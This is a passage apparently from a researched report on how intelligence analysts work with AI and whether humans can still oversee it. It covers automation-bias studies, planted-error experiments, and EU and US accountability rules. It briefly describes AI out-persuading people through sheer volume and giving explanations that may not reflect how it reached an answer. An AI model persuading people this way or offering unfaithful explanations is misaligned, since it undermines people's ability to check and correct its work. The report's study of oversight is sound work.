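None of these systems contributed much without a request. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied one that did, an agent named Alex Ivy that took part in a team's text chat. It decided when to speak based on set triggers, such as the team agreeing too quickly or a member falling silent. It kept the same role throughout and wrote at most roughly 30% of the messages.

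The participants were undergraduates on an education course, not expert analysts. Seventeen teams met for weekly sessions of about ten minutes, and 48 of their members agreed to let the researchers use their data. Nine teams had a version of the agent that challenged their ideas, and eight had a version that encouraged quieter members to contribute. Both versions came from the same system, so the experiment compares two kinds of teammate rather than a teammate with a tool.

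Students with the supportive agent rated it less helpful in every session than students with the challenging agent rated theirs, but they called it a teammate more often. Teams with the supportive agent also rated their collaboration lower at the start and higher by the end. A one-session trial would not have shown this reversal. The collaboration ratings came from three survey questions whose answers agreed only modestly. The main analysis used four sessions because technical problems and a changed task ruled out others.

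An AI teammate can seem more or less helpful to the port analyst than it is. One that keeps asking about the garrison may annoy her at first but prove valuable later in the week. The study can't show whether this would happen, because it recorded how students talked and how they rated the experience, not whether their answers improved. Alex Ivy also kept the same role from week to week but remembered nothing about individual students.

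Nixon and colleagues cite other researchers who think much of what people call human-AI collaboration is really consultation, delegation or instruction. The records from the two security centres support this view. Analysts consulted the chat model and delegated to the Companion, but they did not regularly build an explanation with the AI at either centre.

### Longer work in AI laboratories

The most recent figures on work that lasts hours or days come from the companies that sell the AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" for work at the level it calls AL4, which Claude does under human supervision.

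The percentage doesn't distinguish delegation from teamwork, because supervised work could be either. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so an outside check would be valuable before anyone relies on the trend.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction while people set the priorities. According to OpenAI figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

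That share is much higher than the 16% of university tickets in which an analyst sent a further message. Longer work plausibly needs more help, since an early mistake has more time to cause damage. But the two organisations counted different things, and an OpenAI intervention might be anything from restarting a crashed program to changing the hypothesis. OpenAI's figure also leaves out failed tasks, some of which a person might have rescued. At most, it suggests that complete delegation was not yet normal for a day's research, even at a company with strong reasons to try it.

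### A record that would settle the question

To find out whether analysts use AI as a teammate, researchers would need to see who contributed each idea and what the other party did with it. Chat logs and final reports contain only part of this information. The port analyst should note her first explanation, and how confident she is in it, before she sees the AI's. The system should then save every request, every source that either of them opens, and every draft. This record will show how each influenced the other. For example, the AI might suggest a change of garrison, which leads her to search for housing leases, or she might find a lease that makes the AI drop the idea of an attack.

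People who did not build the system could then classify each important step. A step counts as tool use if the AI did only what the analyst asked and she connected the results. It counts as delegation if she gave the AI the question and did not step in again until she accepted or rejected the answer. For joint problem-solving, the analyst and the AI must each repeatedly change the other's work, including the question or the list of explanations. A single week might contain all three, so the researchers should count the steps and hours spent on each instead of giving the week one label.

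The record also has to include work that analysts did without the AI. The university study covers only the tickets they chose to give it. If analysts used the Companion for easy alerts and investigated difficult ones alone, a study of its logs would overstate the AI's part in the centre's work. An agency could log every question analysts work on for six months, or randomly assign questions to be worked on with or without the AI.

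Outcomes are harder to record. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. They should not see the AI's draft, and their sample should include plenty of alerts that everyone had agreed were benign. On questions like the port, where the truth may take years to emerge, a second team could at least read the same reports and see whether it reaches the same judgement.

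CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the eSentire study, plans to follow analysts' use of the model for two years and compare their accounts with the logs. The results will help show whether analysts move from short questions to longer collaboration as they gain experience. They will be less informative about intelligence work unless intelligence agencies keep similar records and let someone study them.

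Analysts would also have to trust whoever reads such a detailed record. At the university, only the research team, not managers, could see the Companion's logs. If the port analyst expected her supervisor to read every abandoned idea, she might stop testing weak explanations with the AI and use it only for safe requests. Recording her work would then have caused the tool use that appears in the record.

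## Whether a person who shares the reasoning can still check it

After a week of joint work, the port analyst knows the explanation better than any reviewer will. She knows which leases the AI relied on and why she and the AI stopped considering an attack. But because she helped build the explanation, she may be slow to see its flaws. For oversight, the central question in the dispute between tools and teammates is whether she can still find the AI's errors.

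### Influence before the conclusion

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, argued in *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026 that generative AI differs from the technology analysts had before. New sensors and faster computers changed what went into analysis, but people still weighed the evidence and argued about what it meant. Generative AI also proposes hypotheses, summarises and constructs narratives, so Pfaff calls it the first "cognitive technology" and a co-author of the analyst's reasoning.

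In her account, the AI influences the analysis before there is a conclusion to check, because it affects how the analyst frames the problem and which options she considers. Human colleagues influence each other in the same way, but an AI can do so repeatedly, more consistently and on a larger scale than any colleague could. Suppose that on Monday it suggests sorting the port evidence under "attack" and "exercise", and the analyst agrees because both headings are sensible. On Friday she carefully checks the draft's case for choosing "exercise" over "attack", but nobody has checked the list of options, which leaves out a change of garrison.

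According to Pfaff, analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and a model can produce many convincing hypotheses that are wrong. Junior analysts may have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach judgement. Analysts may drift towards mainstream interpretations, although their professional standards encourage dissent. Under time pressure, they may accept the AI's text uncritically. In Pfaff's account, the analyst, who used to make sense of the situation herself, becomes an "arbiter of synthetic cognition" who judges reasoning the AI has already produced.

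Pfaff makes five recommendations. Agencies should mark which contributions came from AI and describe the prompts that produced them. They should require dissent, devil's advocacy and other structured techniques that keep human thinking central. They should use several AI models alongside human judgement, so that analysts do not all reach the same answer. They should train analysts to understand AI's limitations and evaluate its output critically. They should also keep audit logs, add validation steps and hold after-action reviews when an AI-derived judgement proves wrong.

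Her article makes an argument but reports no experiment. She also claims that AI cannot think, based partly on the fact that language models produce text denying that they can create new knowledge. That text is weak evidence, since it depends on how developers trained the model. But her main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because even an AI that reasoned superbly would shape the list of options just as early.

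The first recommendation is hard to combine with close teamwork. Cohen and colleagues use "teamness" to mean the degree to which people and AI produce results that nobody can divide into separate contributions. If the port explanation has a lot of teamness, the analyst can't mark which parts came from the AI. A log could still show who first mentioned the leases, so a reviewer would know where to look.

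### Catching errors early

Supporters of joint work reply that the analyst can correct a mistake before anything depends on it. Suppose that on Tuesday the AI reads a two-month lease as a two-year lease. The analyst opens the document, sees the mistake and corrects it that afternoon. A reviewer who receives the finished draft on Friday will find the error only by opening the right citation. By then, paragraphs on housing, schools and the garrison rely on the misreading, and the reviewer has to work out which of them are still correct.

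This is a good reply for errors the analyst can recognise, but a much weaker one for a missing explanation, which gives her nothing to correct. She also builds on what she has already agreed to, so if she approved the timeline on Tuesday and ranked the sources on Wednesday, questioning the framing on Friday means throwing out some of her own work.

A study of child-welfare screening suggests that people checking a system also need access to correct records and enough autonomy to act on them. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff who use a risk score to help decide which reports about children need a closer look. The software had miscalculated some of the inputs. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, the screeners could override faulty scores because they had both the records and the autonomy.

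Their evidence did not come from the score. The port analyst is in the same position if she reads the leases herself. If she reads only the AI's summaries of them, joining the work early gives her little protection.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

A formula separates the ways in which a person and an AI can end up with a wrong judgement:

Final error = e × m + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the AI's error rate, m is the share of those errors the person misses, and f is the share of correct output the person overturns. The figures below are illustrative. The AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. An independent checker misses 20% of its errors and overturns 5% of its correct output. A co-author who shared the reasoning misses 60% of the errors but overturns 1% of the correct output.

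| Per 100 cases | Independent checker | Co-author |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that get through | 2 | 6 |
| Correct output overturned | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong final judgements | 6.5 | 6.9 |

The checker stops eight of the AI's ten errors and the co-author stops four, yet the two teams' totals are almost the same. An agency therefore can't measure oversight by comparing team accuracy.

The difference becomes clear when the AI makes more errors, perhaps because the question is unfamiliar or another government has planted false reports. If the AI's error rate rises to 30%, the checker's total error rate goes from 6.5% to 9.5%, while the co-author's goes from 6.9% to 18.7%.

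Early correction would lower e in the formula, because the co-author would remove some errors before they reach the draft. With a miss rate of 60%, she would have to bring e down from 10% to about 3.3% to let through only two AI errors per 100 cases. She would then make about 3 wrong judgements per 100 cases overall, fewer than the checker. The case for joint work therefore depends on whether she can remove two-thirds of the errors while drafting.

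### Measured miss rates

Experiments have measured how often people miss an AI's errors, mostly in short medical tasks. In an influential 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%.

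Those results correspond to miss rates of roughly 80% and 55%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying them directly to practice, because the researchers only simulated the AI. Users might also lose trust in a system that is wrong in 30% of cases after a few months of real work with it.

Experience made more difference in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the AI. Each group contributed just 30 readings per condition, so the contrast is only suggestive.

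People seem to have more trouble with what an AI leaves out than with what it wrongly includes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study from July 2026 in which ten readers examined mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking cameras showed that they looked slightly less closely at those images. When the AI marked something harmless, the readers did better than they had alone, clearing 39% of these cases instead of 21%. Similarly, the analyst can argue with a bad explanation on the AI's list, but if the list omits the garrison, nothing draws her attention to it.

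Language models produce a similar pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The published counts also give the terms of the formula. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so e was 12.5%. The physicians got 44 of those 92 wrong on their own and 61 wrong after seeing the AI's answer, a miss rate of 66%. When the AI was right, their final answers were still wrong in 67 of 644 decisions, or about 10%. Seeing the AI's answers made the physicians more accurate overall but less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong.

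| Study | Participants | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 55–80%, depending on experience | 18–20% with correct suggestions |
| Study reported by AuntMinnie | 10 mammogram readers | 61% of the cancers the AI missed | 29% of the same cancers without AI |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | 66% | 48% on the same questions before seeing the AI's answer |

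The comparison column matters because a person can miss an AI's error simply by not knowing the answer. In the dermatology study, deference accounts for at most the rise from 48% to 66%.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives firmer evidence of cause. Researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice on three of six written cases for half of the 44 physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for those given unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case. The physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. The training did not fully protect them from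 the planted errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

Some studies report much lower figures, but these measure something else. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7%. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI did not contradict the expert with wrong advice, so it isn't the share of AI errors that experts missed. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

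Evidence closer to intelligence work suggests that users' backgrounds affect how much they over-rely on AI. Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in national security decisions in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) and found that members of the public who knew a little about AI were the most prone to over-rely on it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group had better-calibrated views of AI and less automation bias. The paper attributes the difference to training in decision-making and in AI, though a military academy's students also differ from the public in other ways.

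In nearly all these experiments, people used AI as a tool, receiving a finished suggestion on a task that took minutes. They still missed many of its errors, so keeping AI a tool is not enough to achieve the independent checker's 20%. The experiments also can't show how a week of shared reasoning affects the miss rate. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes a little closer, because its AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses. It too reported a sign of over-reliance, but a consultation is much shorter than the port analyst's week.

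### A persuasive partner

A co-author also hears the AI's arguments at length. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 conversations. In the studies of political attitudes, members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

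The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since received coaching.

The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, which nobody would do at the port. The participants were also not experts with a week to look things up. The AI's lead was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). An analyst's AI may still overwhelm her with facts if it normally gives long, dense answers. The agency could limit it to short messages that each make one claim and link to one source. That would slow the AI down, but it would give the analyst time to open the lease before more arguments arrived.

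Reading the AI's reasoning may not let her check it, because, as Etzioni pointed out, a system's explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two relevant studies. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

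A stated reason is most useful when it makes a claim she can test elsewhere. If the reason is "The families signed two-year leases", she can check the leases. She should treat "The overall pattern favours a garrison" as an opinion, because it doesn't identify anything she can check.

### Judging before seeing the AI's view

A simple precaution is for people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests that radiologists do this after reading each image unaided. The port analyst would list her own explanations on Monday and, because of the copying in the clinician trial, would not show the AI her list until it had given its own.

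Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's protects the analyst's framing, which is where Pfaff expects the damage. But people may still abandon a correct view. The dermatology physicians all answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. Even then, the written answer is useful because a reviewer can see that the analyst changed her mind and ask what evidence changed it. The analyst would also have to repeat the exercise whenever the work raised a question she had not considered on Monday.

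### A reviewer outside the joint work

The agency could give the question to a second analyst who has not read the conversation. She should receive the reports and write down her own explanations before she sees the draft, since the draft would pass on the same framing. Repeating the whole week's work would take a lot of time, but she would need less if she spent an afternoon on the framing and checked a sample of the evidence, including some of the reports the filter discarded.

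Other AI models can do some of the checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI each considered six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on the average score from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much the other models' ratings contributed.

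The result gives some support to Pfaff's recommendation to use several models. The value of doing this at the port would depend on what the models read. If the shared folder lacks the navy's warning to shipping, three more models that read the folder will also miss it, but a person who talks to different colleagues might hear about it.

### Evidence shown at source

Checking has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The Companion's screenshots helped because they made checking easier. Wang and Kuang want every theme that an AI proposes to link to the exact quotations behind it, so that a whole team can inspect the same evidence.

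But Chanda and colleagues found that citations can also mislead. When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 34.0% if they did not. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. No source could really have supported those wrong answers. The cited passages were about the right disease or drug but only seemed to settle the question.

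The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so the study doesn't prove that the citations caused the change. It does suggest that the port system's screen could separate sources that establish a claim from those that only mention its subject. For example, a report that names both the brigade and the port doesn't show that the brigade is staying. The analyst would have to check the system's classification of sources too.

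### When the analyst and the AI disagree

Open disagreement is a good opportunity to find an error, but how people resolve it may depend on how they regard the AI. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, propose that people who see an AI as an advanced tool treat a disagreement as a technical matter, which they can settle by examining the data and the method. People who see it as humanlike may experience a clash between two accounts of the situation and feel that the AI is unsupportive, and resolving this takes dialogue and trust. Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary because there is still little evidence about conflicts with AIs that people see as humanlike.

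Seeing the AI as a teammate may weaken oversight if it leads analysts to settle disagreements by compromise. Compromise is a sensible way to divide work but a poor way to settle a question of fact. If the AI identifies the soldiers as a new garrison and the analyst thinks they are on exercise, splitting the difference produces a 50% forecast that neither has evidence for. Ignoring the AI is no better. Matthews and colleagues note that operators of older automation commonly ended conflicts by ignoring the machine, and so lost its help when it was right. The agency could require that each disagreement either be resolved with evidence that both sides have to explain or remain visible in the draft.

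When nobody disagrees, the system could routinely raise objections. Wang and Kuang recommend that it bring up outlying data and alternative framings, which would spare a junior analyst the social risk of contradicting a senior one. They also caution that an AI that decides which debates take place is already interpreting the evidence. People outside the joint work should therefore be able to add objections too.

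### Practice without AI

All these remedies assume that the analyst can recognise a bad explanation, but she may lose that ability if the AI usually supplies the good ones. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use a model as an answer engine may generate fewer hypotheses themselves. Much of the support for this warning comes from viewpoint papers and surveys, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The risk is greatest for new analysts, who may never acquire the skill.

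Training in how AI works addresses a different need. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) wants analysts to ask which questions a system can answer, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and what its output represents. He also says that outputs analysts could not have produced themselves need closer scrutiny. A course can teach the port analyst to ask where the AI's list of explanations came from, but she has to be able to write such a list herself to notice that the list leaves out the garrison.

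She could keep that ability by working on some questions alone, perhaps one a month, and comparing her answers with the AI's afterwards. This would also give the agency a current record of how well she does without the AI. If her unaided work got worse each year, her approval of the AI's drafts would become weaker evidence of their quality, even if the drafts were improving.

### Planting errors in a week's work

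To settle the dispute, researchers would have to plant errors in long joint tasks and count how many reach the final judgement. They could use past questions with known answers, so that no false claim reached a minister. They would change some of the AI's contributions before the analyst saw them, for example by adding a misread lease or a citation that doesn't support its claim. In some tasks, they would remove the correct explanation from the AI's first list. They should also include claims that are true but surprising, because an analyst who rejects everything odd would catch every planted error but also reject a lot of good work.

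One group of analysts would work with the AI all week. A second group would get the same reports and the same number of hours, but would write down their own explanations first and then see only the AI's finished draft. The researchers would record whether and when each analyst caught an error. If an analyst added the missing explanation herself, that would count as catching it. Participants would have to agree beforehand to work with material that might contain false claims, which could make them more watchful than usual.

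Such a study could be much smaller than one that compared accuracy. If the true miss rates were 60% and 20%, about 25 planted errors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with the 440 answers needed to tell 72% accuracy from 80%. In practice, the researchers would need more than 25, because errors planted in the same analyst's week are not independent. They would need nearly 400 if the miss rates were as close as 50% and 40%.

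If early correction works, the co-authors should catch more of the misread leases, and sooner. If Pfaff is right, they should be worse than the second group at noticing the missing explanation. Both predictions could be true, in which case the agency could leave most of the fact-checking to the analyst who did the joint work and ask the outside reviewer to concentrate on the list of explanations.

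## Who is accountable for a judgement AI helped to make

Suppose the minister acts on the port judgement and it proves wrong. The analyst signed it, but the AI proposed one of the explanations, misread a lease and wrote half the text. Most existing rules are written for cases where a person does the reasoning and software assists, so it is fairly clear who is accountable for a tool. These rules are harder to apply to a judgement that an analyst and an AI worked out together.

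### The European test: does the AI influence the decision?

The European Union's AI Act doesn't mention teammates, but it contains a similar distinction. It puts special duties on high-risk AI systems, which include those intended for any use on a fixed list covering eight areas, such as employment, law enforcement and migration. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one:

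- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it does a preparatory task for a later assessment.

The list doesn't include the port question, but it does include examining visa applications, which has much in common with the analyst's work. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that scans visa files, puts pages into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates performs a narrow procedural task. It could lose the exemption if it hid documents, labelled some as more useful than others or suggested what the officer should do next. The Commission doesn't consider scoring or ranking a narrow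 procedural task, because it probably affects the assessment that follows.

A visa office's version of the port filter would therefore probably be high-risk, even though it is a tool by almost every criterion researchers use. The port filter, too, can shape the analyst's explanation without proposing one.

The same model can also be classified differently depending on when the officer uses it. If she has finished her assessment, an AI that points out contradictions or links her conclusions to the evidence may qualify as improving completed work, but one that gives her a substantially different answer does not. Recommending an outcome before she decides does not qualify as a preparatory task either, because the Commission limits preparatory tasks to supplying general information, such as the relevant legal provisions.

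A supplier can't avoid high-risk status just by requiring a person to approve the output or by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent builds a timeline, another summarises the file and a third drafts a recommendation, and their joint output materially influences the decision, the Commission would assess them as a single system.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. The Commission's example of a system that does not profile people is a customs system that uses routes, container numbers and payment methods to estimate whether goods break the rules, because it evaluates consignments rather than people. An AI that read named families' leases to predict how long each would stay would be much closer to profiling.

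The supplier decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can demand the documents, order corrections and fine a supplier that misclassified a system to avoid its duties. Suppliers still have an incentive to describe a system as no more than a sorting aid. The draft guidelines that the Commission opened for consultation in May 2026 are not binding, but authorities will probably use them as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*.

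The user may change the task later, as the port analyst did when she asked for scores on Monday and an explanation on Wednesday. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the supplier's duties. The original supplier normally has to help by sharing documents and known faults. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A visa office that let its filter start recommending outcomes could therefore become legally responsible for a model it didn't build, with no right to the supplier's help.

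### What oversight has to make possible

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

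These abilities are easiest to provide when the AI delivers a separate result. A visa officer who receives a recommendation to refuse can reject it and decide the case herself. The port analyst can stop her AI on Friday, but that doesn't remove the headings it suggested on Monday, which she has used all week. To undo its contribution, she would need a version of the work saved before Monday's suggestion and enough time to start again from it. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough either, since the physicians in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output and still became less accurate when the AI's advice was wrong.

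The 2026 amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, left Articles 6(3) and 14 unchanged but postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. The Omnibus also reworded a general duty on training so that organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

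None of this binds an intelligence agency that uses the port AI only for its own work, because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion would not cover the customs service's use of the same system to screen travellers.

### The American test: is the AI a principal basis?

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget set a different test for federal agencies in its memorandum M-25-21. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes the definition: AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects, including on individuals. For such AI, agencies must follow minimum practices for managing risk. They had 365 days to document compliance, according to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated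 AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, and they must disclose any waivers. PolicyRisk, a reference wiki, listed the memorandum as still in force in May 2026.

An AI can materially influence a decision without being a principal basis for it, so the American test probably covers less. Applied to visa cases, the two tests might come out as follows:

| What the AI does | Exempt under Article 6(3)? | A principal basis under M-25-21? |
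|---|---|---|
| Puts pages into fixed folders | Probably | No |
| Scores documents and hides the low-scoring ones | Probably not | Probably not, since the officer decides from the rest |
| Checks a finished assessment for contradictions | Probably | Probably not |
| Works out the assessment with the officer | No | Depends on how much she relied on it |
| Drafts the assessment for her approval | No | Probably |

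The American test is hard to apply to joint work. After exchanging ideas with an AI for a week, an officer may honestly believe that it only helped her think, and nobody can easily show otherwise. An agency that wanted to avoid the extra duties could describe almost any joint work that way.

The memorandum also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) explains that the policies target software people use mainly for its AI. The exclusion made sense when the AI in a word processor corrected spelling. But a writing assistant in the same program can now draft the conclusion of an assessment, and it would be odd if the duties depended on whether the officer used that assistant or a separate AI tool.

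M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, so an American port analyst would have to look to the rules for intelligence analysis itself.

### Directive 203 and the port judgement

Those rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive predates today's language models and doesn't mention AI, even in its 2022 version. It applies to the finished product, however the analyst produced it.

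Four of its requirements matter most here. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods, explain how uncertain their main judgements are and why, distinguish intelligence information from their own assumptions and judgements, and assess plausible alternative explanations.

The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. It bars analysts from stating a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because confidence concerns the basis for the judgement. The port analyst might write, "The activity is likely an exercise. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because we have few reports from inside the base."

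| Requirement | With the port filter | With a co-drafted judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Describe sources and methods | Intact if she reads what she cites and mentions the filter | Strained if she knows some reports only from the AI's summaries |
| Explain uncertainty | Mostly intact, if she allows for the reports nobody read | Strained if the AI suggested the probability and she can't explain it |
| Separate information, assumptions and judgements | Intact | Strained if the AI's inferences enter the evidence file as facts |
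| Assess alternatives | She makes the list, but the filter may have removed the evidence for one of them | Strained if the AI decided which alternatives to consider |

The directive also says that analysis should draw on all relevant information available, but the filter discards some of it. The analyst can address this openly by auditing what the filter discards and stating its estimated recall.

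The third requirement is the hardest to meet in joint work. Suppose the AI writes in the shared evidence file, "The soldiers' families have settled near the port." The underlying report says only that 40 families signed two-year leases. "Settled" is a judgement, and it assumes that people who sign for two years intend to stay. If the army pays the rent and can cancel at a month's notice, the leases are much weaker evidence that the families intend to stay. The directive says that analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. The analyst can't do that if she doesn't notice the assumption in the AI's sentence.

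She could ask the AI to label each sentence in the file as information, assumption or judgement, and then check the labels against the reports. That would take time, but she would catch the word "settled" before three paragraphs depended on it.

The directive was difficult to apply even before AI. The National Intelligence University found that the directive doesn't define levels of confidence, so analysts and agencies have used the term inconsistently. If the port AI proposes "moderate confidence", the analyst may not know which meaning applies.

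A companion directive on sourcing raises a similar problem. *Show Your Work*, by pangearesearch, explains that analysts must cite a source whenever a judgement, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on it. The analyst can cite the lease that supports the garrison explanation, but the requirement offers little help in deciding how to credit the AI that generated the explanation, because the AI is not evidence for it.

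The CIA's Michael Ellis has raised related questions, such as how to source AI-assisted analysis and tell it apart from human judgement. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that agencies should redesign their standards because they wrote them for human workflows. The four requirements above may not need a redesign, since a minister should expect clear sources, honest uncertainty and real alternatives whoever drafted the text. The weak point is how an agency checks that the analyst met the requirements. The directive tells analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, and a reviewer can normally question the author about both, but an analyst who worked with AI can answer only for her own share of the work.

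### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame in such cases a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Many people blamed the pilots, but she points out that automation had also left them with little practice at the kind of flying they suddenly had to do.

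The port analyst is in a similar position if she has ten minutes to approve a draft the AI wrote alone. She didn't choose the model, the deadline or the sources it could reach, but her name is on the judgement. A week of joint work gives her more control, so holding her responsible is fairer, at least for mistakes she had a realistic chance of noticing. But she may feel more in control than she is, because if the AI framed the question on Monday, all her later decisions were choices among its options.

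Sellen and Horvitz share Elish's concern but still want a clear hierarchy with a person in charge. They concede that human oversight doesn't always improve results, since machines are more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses. In their view, the hierarchy makes clear who is accountable, and that person then has a duty to make sure someone evaluates the best information and thinks through the consequences. An analyst who expects to defend the judgement to the minister has a good reason to open the leases.

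The experiment with managers gives this reply some support. The small subgroup that felt less responsible for an "AI employee's" work also checked it less accurately, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other. But an incentive can't help someone find an error she has no means of finding. It may even lead her to agree with the AI to protect her career, if her superiors would forgive a mistake she shared with it but not one she made by overruling it.

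An agency can keep the named signatory and still divide responsibility according to who could have prevented each error. The analyst should answer for an error she could have prevented by opening the lease. If the filter discarded the housing reports because a manager set the threshold too high, the manager should answer for that. If a supplier replaced the model midweek without telling anyone, the supplier should explain the change. Directive 203 already supports part of this division, because it makes agency heads responsible for ensuring that their products meet the standards.

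It also gives analysts somewhere to complain. Each agency must name someone to handle analysts' concerns about the standards, and ODNI has an independent ombuds for cases that the agency can't resolve or keep confidential. An analyst who has to sign drafts she has no time to check could raise the problem this way before anything goes wrong.

### What a reviewable record contains

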